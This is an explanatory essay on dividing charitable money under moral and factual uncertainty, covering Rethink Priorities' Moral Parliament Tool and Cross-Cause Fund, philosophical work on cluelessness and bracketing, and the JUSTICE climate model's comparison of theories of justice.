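It describes each of 19 hypothetical projects by how its benefits divide among the same features, how large the benefits would be if it succeeded (its "scale"), and how likely it is to fail or do harm. Combining the two descriptions gives the project's score under that worldview. By default, returns diminish as a project receives more money.

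The researchers chose one parliament's delegates to resemble the effective altruism movement, using a 2019 survey in which 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering but not about adding pleasure. The parliament considered nine projects, three each on global health, animals and global catastrophes.

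| Rule | How it works | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follow the worldview with the highest credence | Mostly projects against global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Average the scores by credence | AI safety and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Eliminate the project with the fewest first choices until one has a majority | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Choose the division that most delegates accept | A mixture, with little for ordinary global health projects |
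| Moral marketplace | Let each worldview spend its own share | A very wide spread |
| Nash bargaining | Let worldviews make deals that benefit everyone | Almost the same as the marketplace |

The last two rules gave nearly the same result because the program found few deals to make. In approval voting, delegates accept any division that gives them at least 80% of their best achievable score. A different threshold could change the result.

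The researchers also tested how much the results depended on one factual assumption, the scale of the Cassandra Fund. This imaginary charity warns the public about threats to human existence to win support for safety laws. Its original scale was already more than a thousand times that of a tuberculosis project. In a parliament that represented all the worldviews equally, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the researchers made its scale ten times larger, it became a favourite under the first two methods but still did poorly under approval voting. Delegates who care only about people alive now gain nothing from a bigger future, and approval voting doesn't let other delegates' stronger support make up for that.

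The results show how the rules behave, but they are weak evidence about which projects deserve money. The researchers chose the scales partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in a sensible order, so the rankings reflect their prior judgments. They also found it hard to agree on the settings, and they warn that views based on duties and permissions may not fit a scoring system at all.

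*We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* used the tool to show that, with the same moral and factual beliefs, at least 75% of the money could go to global health, to animal welfare or to preventing global catastrophes, depending on the rule. Adding a tenth project, on cruel methods of pest control, substantially changed the result under one voting rule. The article argues that the philosophical case for any one rule is weaker evidence than a single randomised trial, which donors would probably not trust on its own, and that this is a reason to diversify.

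A funder who is unsure which rule to use can treat that choice as another uncertainty and average the recommendations of several rules. This can waste money. Suppose she gives half her credence to Nash bargaining, which puts everything into alignment, and half to separate spending. The average gives two-thirds of the budget to alignment and a sixth to each of the other projects, and it scores 86.7, 33.3 and 83.3 for the three friends. Putting everything into alignment scores 90, 40 and 100, which is better for all three.

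### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began using a more elaborate model to allocate real money. Its Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and divides them among eight other funds: two that work on global health, three on animal welfare, and one each on nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI.

The model estimates what each fund would achieve in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. It does this under eight risk profiles, which represent different attitudes to unlikely, extreme or harmful outcomes. A worldview combines one risk profile with a weight for each period and a weight for each kind of benefit, such as an extra year of human life or one less year of suffering for a chicken. The team uses 14 worldviews and gives a credence to each.

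At launch, the model used nine aggregation methods, each of which used those worldviews' scores to divide an assumed $200 million budget in steps of $2 million. The recommended split was the average of the nine results, weighted by the team's credence in each method. The model now uses six methods, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*. The organization's *Frequently asked questions* adds that the team prioritizes bargaining methods, which make it harder for one extreme view to control the budget.

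Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* illustrates that danger with actual scores. The Donor Compass is a quiz that lets donors run the model with their own answers. In the example below, the donor cares only about humans and gives a weight of 0.1 to benefits more than 500 years away. The first column of scores averages all possible outcomes, and the second sharply discounts the best 2.5% of them.

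| Fund | Neutral about risk | Sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biological threats) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The huge numbers represent all the people who might live if humanity survives. The sceptical profile discounts the best outcomes but still counts the worst ones in full, so a small chance that a fund makes extinction more likely can outweigh everything else. The AI fund's score falls the most, from very good to catastrophic, only because the donor treats unlikely successes differently, even though her values haven't changed.

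Now suppose a donor with $10 million is 80% confident in the sceptical profile and 20% confident in the neutral one. If she divides the money between the profiles in proportion to her confidence, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. If she averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because 10³¹ is still enormous after she multiplies it by 0.2.

Under the team's own worldviews and credences, animal welfare receives the largest share of the fund, 46% at launch according to one commenter. Rethink Priorities explains that many animals may suffer, that some of the work helps large numbers of them cheaply, and that its effects are easier to observe than those of work on global catastrophes. Rethink Priorities does not claim that the split is precise. On the *Cross-Cause Fund* homepage, it says it is less confident in the division between AI, nuclear weapons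 and biological threats than in the rest of the split, because that division depends on very uncertain estimates of how much each contributes to the risk of extinction. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution followed the recommended split and came to more than $700,000.

### Raising the discount for AI

One reader doubted that so much money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world and make today's campaigns irrelevant. The launch version of the model accounted for this by cutting the score of every fund except the AI fund by 40%. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that he chose 40% after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, and that he would like a more rigorous figure.

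He also reported that raising the cut to 90% barely changes the share for animal welfare, gives AI only slightly more, and leaves the three catastrophic-risk funds with less in total. The total probably falls because the cut also applies to the biological and nuclear funds.

The table of scores helps to explain this. Going from a 40% cut to a 90% cut makes the other funds' scores six times smaller. On a worldview where the AI fund scores 10³⁰ and global health scores 20,000, a factor of six is trivial. Where the AI fund scores below zero, making its rivals less effective doesn't make it attractive. The discount can change the order only on worldviews where the scores are already close. The result is therefore robust to one kind of uncertainty about AI but very sensitive to attitudes to risk. The team has since replaced the single discount with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can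 be greater than 1 if AI is likely to make that fund's work more effective.

### Criticisms of the fund

The most obvious complaint is that the team chose the credences. Rethink Priorities agrees that there is no clear-cut way to choose them and that reasonable changes could shift the allocation meaningfully. When asked whether any weight on the distant future would outweigh everything else, Laura Duffy of the team replied that the model can be sensitive to it. But five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, ignore everything more than 100 years away. This keeps enormous estimates of future value from controlling part of the budget, but it also makes the allocation depend heavily on that 30%. The team has promised a detailed sensitivity analysis but has not yet published it.

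Nick Laing, another commenter, worried that most of the researchers seemed to have backgrounds in animal welfare or global catastrophes, and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Davis answered that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, that the project's leader started out in global health research, and that critics can inspect and challenge the published assumptions. After Vasco Grilo asked where the figures came from, Rethink Priorities corrected its range for the number of hens that a dollar of cage-free campaigning helps from 3.6–22 to 3.6–29. But hundreds of small judgements can be biased in the same direction even if none is an error that a critic could identify.

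Other readers couldn't find their own moral views in the model. One took a figure of 60% credence in consequentialism from the team's spreadsheet, but his own credence was much lower, and he preferred W. D. Ross's theory of several basic duties that can conflict. Grilo complained that the quiz gives donors no option between saying that animals don't matter at all and saying that a shrimp matters at least 0.1% as much as a human. The team directed both to an advanced version with adjustable settings, which helps Grilo more than the follower of Ross. The model omits virtue ethics, and Rethink Priorities describes its versions of non-consequentialist theories as proxies for what those theories would recommend, since the theories' reasoning doesn't reduce to a single score. The lawyer who objects to imposing risks without consent would have to express her objection as an attitude to risk, even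 though the two are different.

The model also leaves out most side effects. Grilo argued that changing how farmers keep hens changes how much land they use for feed, and that the effect on ants and termites in the soil could be larger than the effect on the hens. Duffy replied that the team has no framework for measuring such effects consistently across all the funds and doesn't know whether they are good or bad. Grilo pointed out that the model does include effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. She answered that researchers have established ways to model those, and that people at least agree the end of human civilisation would be bad.

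The first half of that answer is reasonable, but the second half assumes away the disagreement that makes extinction prevention a hard case for the funder. Her suffering-focused friend thinks a surviving civilisation could do more harm than good. The model measures the catastrophic-risk funds in years of human life and omits any suffering the survivors might cause.

The model also does not rank different kinds of AI safety work. It includes AI safety only as Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, so a donor can use it to decide how much to give to AI safety instead of malaria nets or hen welfare, but not whether to fund alignment or conflict reduction. The funder could borrow its method by replacing the eight funds with her seven kinds of work. She would then have to estimate the effects of each one herself, including whether preventing extinction reduces or increases suffering in the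 long run, because no published dataset contains those estimates.

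## The doubt that any intervention is robustly good

The funder made up every score in her tables. Some philosophers doubt that even a good research team could replace them with real estimates, because people can't foresee most of a project's effects. If they are right, she can't tell whether a project does more good than harm on even one moral view, let alone on all of them.

### Effects that nobody can weigh

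Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, considers the trivial act of helping an old lady across the road. It delays a few passers-by, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children they have. Those children do things that others would not have done, and the effects continue for centuries. We can't assume that the good and bad effects will nearly cancel. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total of a million effects will be, on average, about 800 units from zero.

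Greaves doesn't think this should stop anyone from helping. For every way helping could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way walking past could. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't.

The overall effect of charity is harder to judge. Malaria nets save children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both for and against a larger population. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on a government to provide health care itself. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves calls this predicament complex cluelessness, and it seems common in AI safety work. Alignment research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI systems easier to sell and so speed up a dangerous race.

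Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position has a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, defends the maximality rule for acting on such a set. Under this rule, one option is preferable to another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the set, and a person may choose any option to which no other is preferable.

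*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) describes a donor who can either buy malaria nets, which are worth 10 points to a child they save, or grant a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. Future generations get −100 points if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. If she grants the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, so the expected total is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If she buys the nets, she knows only that the chance is between 30% and 80%, so the expected total is between 15 and −60. Since 6 falls within this range, the nets are not better than the wish, worse, or equally good, and the maximality rule permits either.

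The funder can do the same calculation for alignment, which scored 90 on the upside-focused view. Suppose there is a chance p that the research speeds up the race, which would subtract 300 points. The expected score is then 90 − 300p. If all she can say is that p lies between 10% and 40%, the score lies between 60 and −30, and she can't say whether the grant is better than leaving the money in the bank. If the grant also did 10 points of certain good, the range would be 70 to −20 and she still couldn't say, whereas even a small bonus would break a tie. Her moral uncertainty plays no part in this, since the calculation uses only the view of a friend who likes alignment.

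### Settling on a number

*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) describes the obvious reply, which is to estimate the long-term effects anyway, "run the numbers" and choose whatever does best in expectation. By this reasoning, if the funder's best guess for p is 25%, alignment scores 15 and she should fund it. Greaves concedes that this reply may be correct. Mogensen calls it naive because it overstates how well the evidence supports any particular figure.

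The reply gives the funder an answer, but a fragile one. Alignment breaks even when p is 30%, so a friend who guessed 35% would keep the money in the bank, and neither could give the other a good reason to change. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers this decisive. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited essays against his version of the argument, and in the comments he wrote that people who choose one precise figure over many others do so for no reason. Another commenter, Arepo, answered that every belief eventually rests on something with no further reason behind it, and that precise expected values have worked well in short-term decisions. This is a fair defence of using best guesses but a poor one of calling the result robust, since a robust grant was supposed not to depend on a guess like 25%.

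A more promising reply accepts ranges but denies that they are so wide. The funder doesn't need to know p, because if she could show that it is below 30%, alignment would beat the bank on every probability she took seriously. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make this reply in a later paper, which Kollin and colleagues quote. They think that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which AI safety work saves as little as one life per $100,000. This is partly because some events, such as extinction, would determine the long-run future, so their value is easier to judge than that of an ordinary side effect.

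Kollin and colleagues think this is far too confident. Even if we knew which of these events were good, we might not know which of our actions make them more likely. They cite Simon Friederich's examples of efforts that could backfire: cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, research on new pathogens might help somebody build a weapon, and publicity about catastrophic risks might give bad actors ideas. These are reasons to widen a range, but a funder could investigate each of them, and some of the ranges would probably narrow.

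Other replies keep the wide ranges but change the decision rule. Elliott Thornley, who won the essay competition (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*), showed that the maximality rule permits too much. Suppose the funder takes two probabilities seriously. Project A scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second, project B scores the reverse, and project C scores 40 on both. The rule permits C because neither A nor B beats it on both probabilities. But splitting the money equally between A and B would score 50 on both, so she can reject C without deciding which probability is right.

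This is a real gain that requires very little sacrifice, but it doesn't help her choose between A and B. One of the judges noted that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option on one set of probabilities and terrible on another, on which leaving to campaign for a pause would be better. It is also hard to tell in practice which options are like C. Thornley proposed a test that used "flanking variants", but the comments below his essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, include a concession that the test doesn't rule anything out.

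Magnus Vinding, who came joint second, objected that under the maximality rule a single probability that gives a different ranking can turn a clear preference into no preference. He would measure how much better one option is than another. One of his formulas divides the gap between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Alignment's range of −30 to 60 has a midpoint of 15 and a half-width of 45, so it is better than the bank to degree 15/45, or one-third. That seems a sensible score for a promising but doubtful grant. But the degree would fall to zero if the top of the range for p were 50% instead of 40%, and the funder has no better reason for choosing 40% than she had for choosing 25%. The formula also ranks the wish above the malaria nets.

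The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, said that none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. They withheld the prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer.

### Futures nobody has listed

The funder could work with p if someone could justify an upper limit on it. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that nobody can, because many of the futures that matter have never occurred to anyone. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which people know the possibilities but not which will happen.

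This point is awkward for methods that test plans in thousands of simulated futures. In the study of carbon taxes and subsidies, a computer searched 30 uncertain inputs for a future that would contradict the findings, but it couldn't search an input that nobody had thought of. Robust satisficing counts the cases where a plan does well enough, but only among cases that somebody has described. The list of moral views is incomplete in the same way. A careful philosopher in 1800 is unlikely to have included a view about the welfare of computer programs.

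Even the futures on the list are hard to value precisely. Suppose the funder sorts them into good, mediocre and terrible ones. Because each category covers countless different worlds, she scores a good future somewhere between 70 and 80, a mediocre one between 30 and 65, and a terrible one between −50 and 0. A project that looks excellent moves 10 percentage points of probability from mediocre to good, and one point from mediocre to terrible. At best, it raises expected value by 4.7 points. But if good futures are worth 70, mediocre ones 65 and terrible ones −50, it lowers expected value by 0.65. To rule out a loss, she would need a much clearer idea of what those futures are like.

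One reply is that the unknown effects cancel, as they do for the old lady. If the funder has no idea whether they are good or bad overall, she can treat them as zero. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, answers that any new discovery would upset this balance. When someone notices an unexpected way for alignment research to backfire, the funder should change her expectations about the effects still undiscovered, but it is unclear by how much. It would be surprising if the updates in each direction always matched exactly.

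The summary also lists an objection from Richard Ngo, that everyday decisions have unforeseen consequences too, yet nobody concludes that we are clueless about which birthday present to buy. DiGiovanni replies that we become clueless only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He thinks comparisons based on the good of everyone who will ever live are far past that threshold. He may be right, but more modest aims could still fall below it. A funder who wanted only to reduce the chance of an AI disaster in the next ten years would have fewer missing details to fill in.

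Several commenters thought the argument made no practical difference. If it is wrong, the funder should do what already looked best, and if it is right, no alternative is any better, so she loses nothing by carrying on. This is quite a persuasive reason to keep giving, but it assumes that her other values have no bearing on how she should spend the money. DiGiovanni points out that rules against dishonesty, or virtues such as compassion, could still guide someone who had stopped trying to add up all the consequences.

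The argument does show that passing a list of tests doesn't prove that a project is robust. Failing a test is still informative, and the water agency was right to repair the weaknesses it found. But a repair can have unforeseen effects, so the funder can't be sure that each repair leaves her better off overall.

### Leaving out what nobody can judge

Most people would buy the malaria nets anyway, because they know that the nets save children and have no idea what happens after that. Kollin and colleagues turn this instinct into a theory called bracketing, which bases a decision on the effects the donor isn't clueless about. In their example, she can't tell which option is better for future generations, so she leaves future generations out of the comparison, and the nets come out ahead by 10 points to 1.

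Suppose a donor is choosing between two projects and has no idea how likely some event is. Project A gives Ann 1 point for certain, and gives 10 points to Bob if the event happens or to Cath if it doesn't. Project B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 points to Cath if the event happens or to Bob if it doesn't. A always produces 11 points in total and B always produces 20, so B seems clearly better.

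"Bottom-up" bracketing nevertheless selects A. It leaves out each person for whom the donor can't tell which project is better. That leaves only Ann, who prefers A, because Bob and Cath are removed. "Top-down" bracketing uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here all three people form such a group, so it selects B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

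*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second place, defends the other version on the ground that reasons to help come from particular people, and only Ann has a clear complaint. One judge replied by giving the name "Twiggy" to whoever would get the 20 points under B. Twiggy is certain to be worse off under A, so Twiggy has a clear complaint too. What bracketing recommends can therefore depend on how we pick out the people involved.

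Both versions can also rank options in a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking one trade at a time might end up with something definitely worse than what she started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her choose a whole plan in advance and reject any plan that involves a definitely worse choice. But she must then sometimes act against bracketing's ranking.

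They suggest that a similar method might work for moral uncertainty, with the funder leaving out any friend whose verdict she couldn't work out. This seems risky. If the funder couldn't tell whether preventing extinction would increase suffering, she would leave out the suffering-focused friend, and everyone who remained would approve of extinction prevention. She would be excluding the friend because the friend's worry was hard to investigate, which is no evidence that it was mistaken.

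### Which moral views to admit

Even a funder who could foresee everything would have to decide whose moral views count. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for agony might welcome a painless extinction, while someone who thinks that every additional happy life makes the world better might want humanity to survive. Any project that changes the chance of survival is harmful according to one of them.

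Whether a project counts as robust therefore depends heavily on how many moral views are on the list. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of being good according to each view, independently of the others. The chance that it is good according to all of them is 73% with three views, 12% with twenty, and 0.5% with fifty. Real views overlap, so the true figures would fall more slowly, but adding a view can never make unanimous approval more likely. If the funder hadn't consulted the suffering-focused friend, even extinction prevention would have beaten keeping the money in the bank on every view in her table. Anyone who calls a project robust across moral views should say which views they checked.

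A natural reply is to consider only plausible views, which rules out the sect that hates bargaining between machines but not views that philosophers actually defend. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* describes a table from Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which tests five views about the value of creating people against twelve awkward cases. Every view has trouble with at least one case. Beckstead favoured the view with the fewest problems, but granted that a different set of cases could have given a different result. Such evidence can make a view less credible, but it can hardly justify ignoring one that many thoughtful people hold.

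The funder could instead require a project to be good according to most views, weighted by her credence in each. If she set the threshold at 80%, a view with 5% credence couldn't rule out a project on its own. This is probably the most workable standard, but she has to state her credences, which minimax regret was meant to make unnecessary. It also ignores how bad a project is according to the remaining views. A project could pass because it has a tiny expected benefit according to views with 85% of her credence, even if it would be catastrophic according to the rest. She could add a limit on the largest regret, but then she would again need a common scale.

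### Rights and permissions

The lawyer has been missing from the tables because they score only outcomes, and she judges what people do to one another. Suppose a laboratory wants to run a test that has a 1% chance of killing a thousand bystanders. The results would cut the chance of another company accidentally killing a thousand people from 5% to 2%. The total risk falls from 5% to about 3%, so any score based on the number of victims improves. The lawyer could still object that the laboratory has no right to impose its 1% risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

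The rows of the table are also too broad for her. "Slowing AI development" could mean publishing research on the dangers or sabotaging a data centre. Even if the two delayed AI by the same amount, she would permit the first and forbid the second. Her permissions can't be treated as scores either, since she may think the funder is free to support any of six projects, or none, without thinking that the six are equally good.

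The simplest remedy is for the funder to discard or redesign whatever the lawyer forbids, then compare the remaining options by their outcomes. This respects the lawyer's beliefs and often sacrifices little, because there is usually a way to pursue the same goal with people's consent. But it gives her a veto no matter how little credence the funder gives her view. If she thought that building advanced AI was itself an unacceptable imposition of risk, for example, she might forbid any grant to an AI company, including grants for alignment. The funder could limit her veto to serious violations, but she would have to decide which violations were serious.

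Views about rights escape only part of the problem of cluelessness. People can avoid telling a lie without forecasting the next thousand years. But a judge quoted by Tremlett and Aldred observed that any plausible moral view will tell people to save two drowning children rather than one if all else is equal, and so needs some account of consequences. A rule against imposing risks also depends on what the risks are. If the funder can say only that a grant's chance of killing bystanders is between almost nothing and 10%, the lawyer may not know whether to forbid the grant.

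### Does robustness favour near-term work?

People with very different moral views are most likely to agree about benefits that are quick, measurable and go to people who already exist. Nearly everyone is glad when a sick child recovers, but the funder's friends dispute the value of a vast future civilisation. So a funder who looks for agreement may drift towards near-term work while believing she has taken no side. Bracketing also tends to favour near-term causes, as Kollin and colleagues openly say. A commenter on *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, adds that without counting far-future effects it would be hard to rank AI risk work above the best work on animal welfare.

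However, near-term work is less robust than it looks. Malaria nets are the standard example of complex cluelessness, and they seem safe only to someone who ignores effects beyond the first few decades. Leaving out later effects may be reasonable, but the upside-focused friend cares mostly about those effects and has no reason to regard leaving them out as neutral.

The bias also depends on which standard of robustness the funder uses. Suppose a health charity scores 2 on the upside-focused view, 5 on the suffering-focused view and 30 on the present-people view. It beats the bank on all three, so it passes a test that requires only that nobody objects. But its largest regret is 98, compared with 40 for conflict reduction, because choosing it gives up nearly everything that two of the friends hoped for. To avoid the bias, a funder should therefore count missed opportunities as well as harms,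 although she can do so only where she has some idea of how large the opportunities are.

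## Whether facts or values decide the ranking

The funder has limited time to make her grants. She could use it to commission forecasts or to discuss ethics with her friends, and the better choice depends on why they disagree. More evidence should settle most of their disputes if they rank projects differently because they expect different outcomes. But if they would still rank the projects differently after accepting the same forecast, more evidence won't help, and she will need a rule for acting without agreement.

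Her own numbers include both kinds of dispute. The upside-focused friend scores alignment at 90 and conflict reduction at 60, while the suffering-focused friend prefers conflict reduction. Suppose they learn that alignment research has a 15% chance of speeding up a dangerous race, which would subtract 300 points on the upside-focused view. Alignment's expected score on that view falls to 45, so the upside-focused friend now prefers conflict reduction too, although her values haven't changed. But learning that AI systems which bargain with each other are likely to conspire against people would only strengthen her preference for alignment, so the two friends would still disagree.

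### Splitting the variance

Modellers often compare the influence of facts and values by asking how much of the variance in a result comes from each. When the funder varied her table, her choice depended on the gap between the largest regrets of alignment and conflict reduction, which (except at very low values of k) was

60k − 80q − 40.

She drew k, the weight on the suffering-focused scores, evenly from 0 to 2, and q, the chance that conflict reduction backfires, evenly from 0 to 0.5. The variance of an even draw is the square of its range divided by 12, so the k term contributes 60² × 2²/12 = 1,200 and the q term contributes 80² × 0.5²/12, or about 133. Values account for 90% of the variance and facts for 10%.

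Suppose she draws k from 0.75 to 1.25 instead. The k term then contributes only 75, and the share due to values falls to 36%, though she has learned nothing new about ethics or AI. A variance share measures how much an input matters over the range someone chose for it, so a researcher who considers only similar moral views will find that values hardly matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) raises a related problem about a benchmark that judges economic plans on eleven components, such as inequality and unmet need. Drawing the weights at random doesn't guarantee neutrality, because a component that varies from 0 to 1 will dominate one that varies within a narrow band, even if their average weights are equal.

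Variance can also be a poor guide to rankings. If an unknown fact could halve or double every project's score on every view, it might explain most of the variance in scores without changing which project came first.

### Four theories of justice in one climate model

The fullest attempt to separate facts from values in this way comes from climate policy. Researchers at Delft University of Technology built JUSTICE, a simulation linking the economy to the climate (an "integrated assessment model"), which Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The model divides the world into 57 regions and runs in one-year steps from 2015 to 2300. Each region's labour, capital and technology determine its output, which determines its emissions, apart from the share it decides to cut. A simple climate model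 called FaIR, which the UN's climate panel also uses, converts the world's emissions into a rise in temperature. Warming then damages each region's economy, while cutting emissions costs the region money.

The model includes two kinds of factual uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, so the researchers use 1,001 versions of the climate. Climate modellers selected these from 1.5 million by checking them against evidence such as past temperatures and the heat content of the oceans. Nobody knows how populations and economies will grow either, so the researchers use five standard scenarios from climate science.

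Values enter through a welfare function, a formula that turns people's consumption in every climate, region and year into one score. It averages over the 1,001 climates, combines the regions, and then adds up the years. The theories of justice differ mainly in how they combine the regions, and the most important number is the inequality-aversion parameter, φ. If region i has a share a(i) of the world's population and consumption per head of c(i), the formula gives

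E = [sum over all regions of a(i) × c(i)^(1 − φ)]^(1/(1 − φ)).

When φ is 1, the formula uses logarithms instead. E is the level of consumption that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution.

Suppose the world has two regions with equal populations, one consuming $5,000 a head and the other $45,000. If φ is 0, E is the ordinary average, $25,000. If φ is 1, E is $15,000, and if φ is 2, it is $9,000. The parameter also affects who should pay for a policy. Suppose the same emissions cut would cost $1,000 a head in the poor region or $5,000 a head in the rich one. If φ is 0, the poor region should pay, because E is then $24,500 instead of $22,500. If φ is 1, the rich region should pay, even though the cost is five times as high, because E is then about $14,100 instead of $13,400.

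The researchers optimised emissions policy separately under four theories.

| Theory | How it combines the regions | Policy it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sets φ to 0 | Similar cuts in rich and poor regions |
| Prioritarian | Sets φ above 0, which gives extra weight to poorer regions | Deep cuts by 2050, mostly in rich regions; warming stays below 2°C |
| Sufficientarian | Follows the utilitarian formula, but the score plunges as any region nears a poverty line of $1.25 a day | Slow cuts at first and faster ones around 2050; the most warming of the four by 2100 |
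| Egalitarian | Follows the prioritarian formula, with a penalty for inequality | Deep cuts by 2050, with a more even burden; warming stays below 2°C |

For each theory, a search program tried 150,000 policies from each of five random starting points. It scored them on welfare, the number of years above a temperature threshold, and the welfare lost to climate damage and to the cost of cutting emissions, measured separately. The search produced a set of policies (a Pareto set) in which none can do better on one measure without doing worse on another. To get one policy for each theory, the researchers took the top 10% on welfare and chose the one that did best on climate.

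They then scored the utilitarian policies with the prioritarian formula, and vice versa, just as the funder scores one friend's favourite project on another friend's view. They found that policies that scored higher on prioritarian welfare scored lower on utilitarian welfare. Higher prioritarian welfare was also associated with fewer years above the temperature threshold, and higher utilitarian welfare with more.

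The researchers also looked for pairs of policies, one from each theory, that did almost equally well on the same measure. The paired policies still divided the burden differently. Among those that did best on temperature, the utilitarian policy put most of the burden on sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia and little or none on Russia, while the prioritarian policy put it on countries such as the United States, Canada and Russia. Two negotiators could therefore agree on how well a policy should perform and still disagree about who should bear the burden.

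### What the variance includes

In *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026) find that normative uncertainty explains more than half of the variance in how much the world should cut emissions by 2050. Uncertainty about population and economic growth explains the next largest share, and uncertainty about how the climate responds explains the least. Uncertainty about population and economic growth matters more towards the end of the century, probably because the scenarios have had longer to diverge.

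So better climate science would do surprisingly little to help a negotiator settle the 2050 target. "Normative" here covers both the theory of justice and the choice of a policy from that theory's Pareto set, such as how much welfare to give up for fewer years above the temperature threshold. Biswas and colleagues find that the theory determines which regions make the cuts, while the choice within the set determines how large the cuts are. They also find that prioritarians favour deeper cuts in every scenario, so the theory has some effect on the total. Still, much of the variance in the total may come from disagreements that two utilitarians could have with each other.

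Some of those disagreements may be about facts. The welfare score already includes the model's estimate of the damage from warming. Someone who insists on a lower temperature than the one with the best score might value an undamaged planet for its own sake, or might think that the model underestimates the damage. Either that value or that factual belief would lead her to the same policy in the set.

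The parameter φ raises a similar problem. The model's utilitarian formula averages consumption across regions before it allows for diminishing returns, so an extra dollar counts the same in a poor region as in a rich one. Most utilitarians would say the dollar does more good in the poor region. If doubling anyone's consumption does them the same amount of good, a utilitarian who gives nobody priority should rank distributions within a year exactly as the model does when φ is 1. Part of what the model treats as a dispute about justice could therefore be a dispute about how much money helps people, which researchers can study.

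The theories also differ in whether they discount the future. JUSTICE apparently drops the discount rate from the prioritarian and egalitarian formulas but keeps it in the utilitarian and sufficientarian ones. The prioritarian and egalitarian policies are also the ones that keep warming below 2°C, through early emissions cuts. Those cuts may result as much from the weight given to future generations as from the weight given to the poor. That is still a difference in values, but a negotiator who attributed it only to concern for the poor would start the wrong discussion.

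An earlier Delft study also suggests that how modellers set up the problem can matter more than which theory they choose. In *Climate Justice Behind the Veil of Aggregation*, Reddel (2022) used an older model, RICE, to compare the same four theories. He optimised policies for each theory twice, once with gains and losses combined in a single welfare score and once with losses from climate damage as a separate objective. Separating the losses changed the recommended policies more than switching between theories did.

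How much the facts matter also depends on the question. In *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2025) fixed a cap on total emissions and asked how utilitarians and prioritarians would divide the allowed emissions among regions. Each theory's division hardly changed across socioeconomic scenarios. Better growth forecasts would therefore do little to settle who should cut emissions, even if they helped settle how much the world should cut in 2100.

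The same researchers are more hopeful about policies that adapt as conditions change. In *Adaptive Strategies to Reconcile Diverse Equity Preferences in Climate Policies*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2024) report that such policies can help people with different ideas of justice find common ground. This is plausible where people disagree partly because they fear different futures, but the policies in JUSTICE respond to temperature, and knowing the temperature can't settle the ethical part of a dispute.

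### The opposite finding from philanthropy

Rethink Priorities drew nearly the opposite lesson from its Moral Parliament Tool. It considers the main factual uncertainties "at least as important as moral uncertainty", given the moral views that are popular in effective altruism. If a user makes the benefits of Artists without Borders, an imaginary charity in the tool, large enough, it ranks first under almost every worldview, with negative utilitarianism the exception. The Cassandra Fund ranks first under about half the worldviews, even with fairly modest benefits, if the user assumes that it has a 10% chance of success and no risk of backfiring.

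These findings are compatible with the Delft result because the two models vary different things. The versions of the climate in JUSTICE must all fit the historical record, which limits how much they can differ, while its moral theories disagree sharply about the claims of the poor. The parliament that represents effective altruism is two-thirds utilitarian, so many of its members already have similar values. But its projects range from direct cash transfers to preventing human extinction, and no historical record exists for checking the benefits of preventing extinction. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* would lead us to expect whichever varies more, the facts or the values, to have the larger effect on the ranking in each model.

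The models are also used to answer different questions. All the moral views in JUSTICE support some emissions cuts, but they differ on how much to cut and who should do it. The tool is used to choose which of several very different projects to fund, and a project that doesn't work is a bad choice on almost any view.

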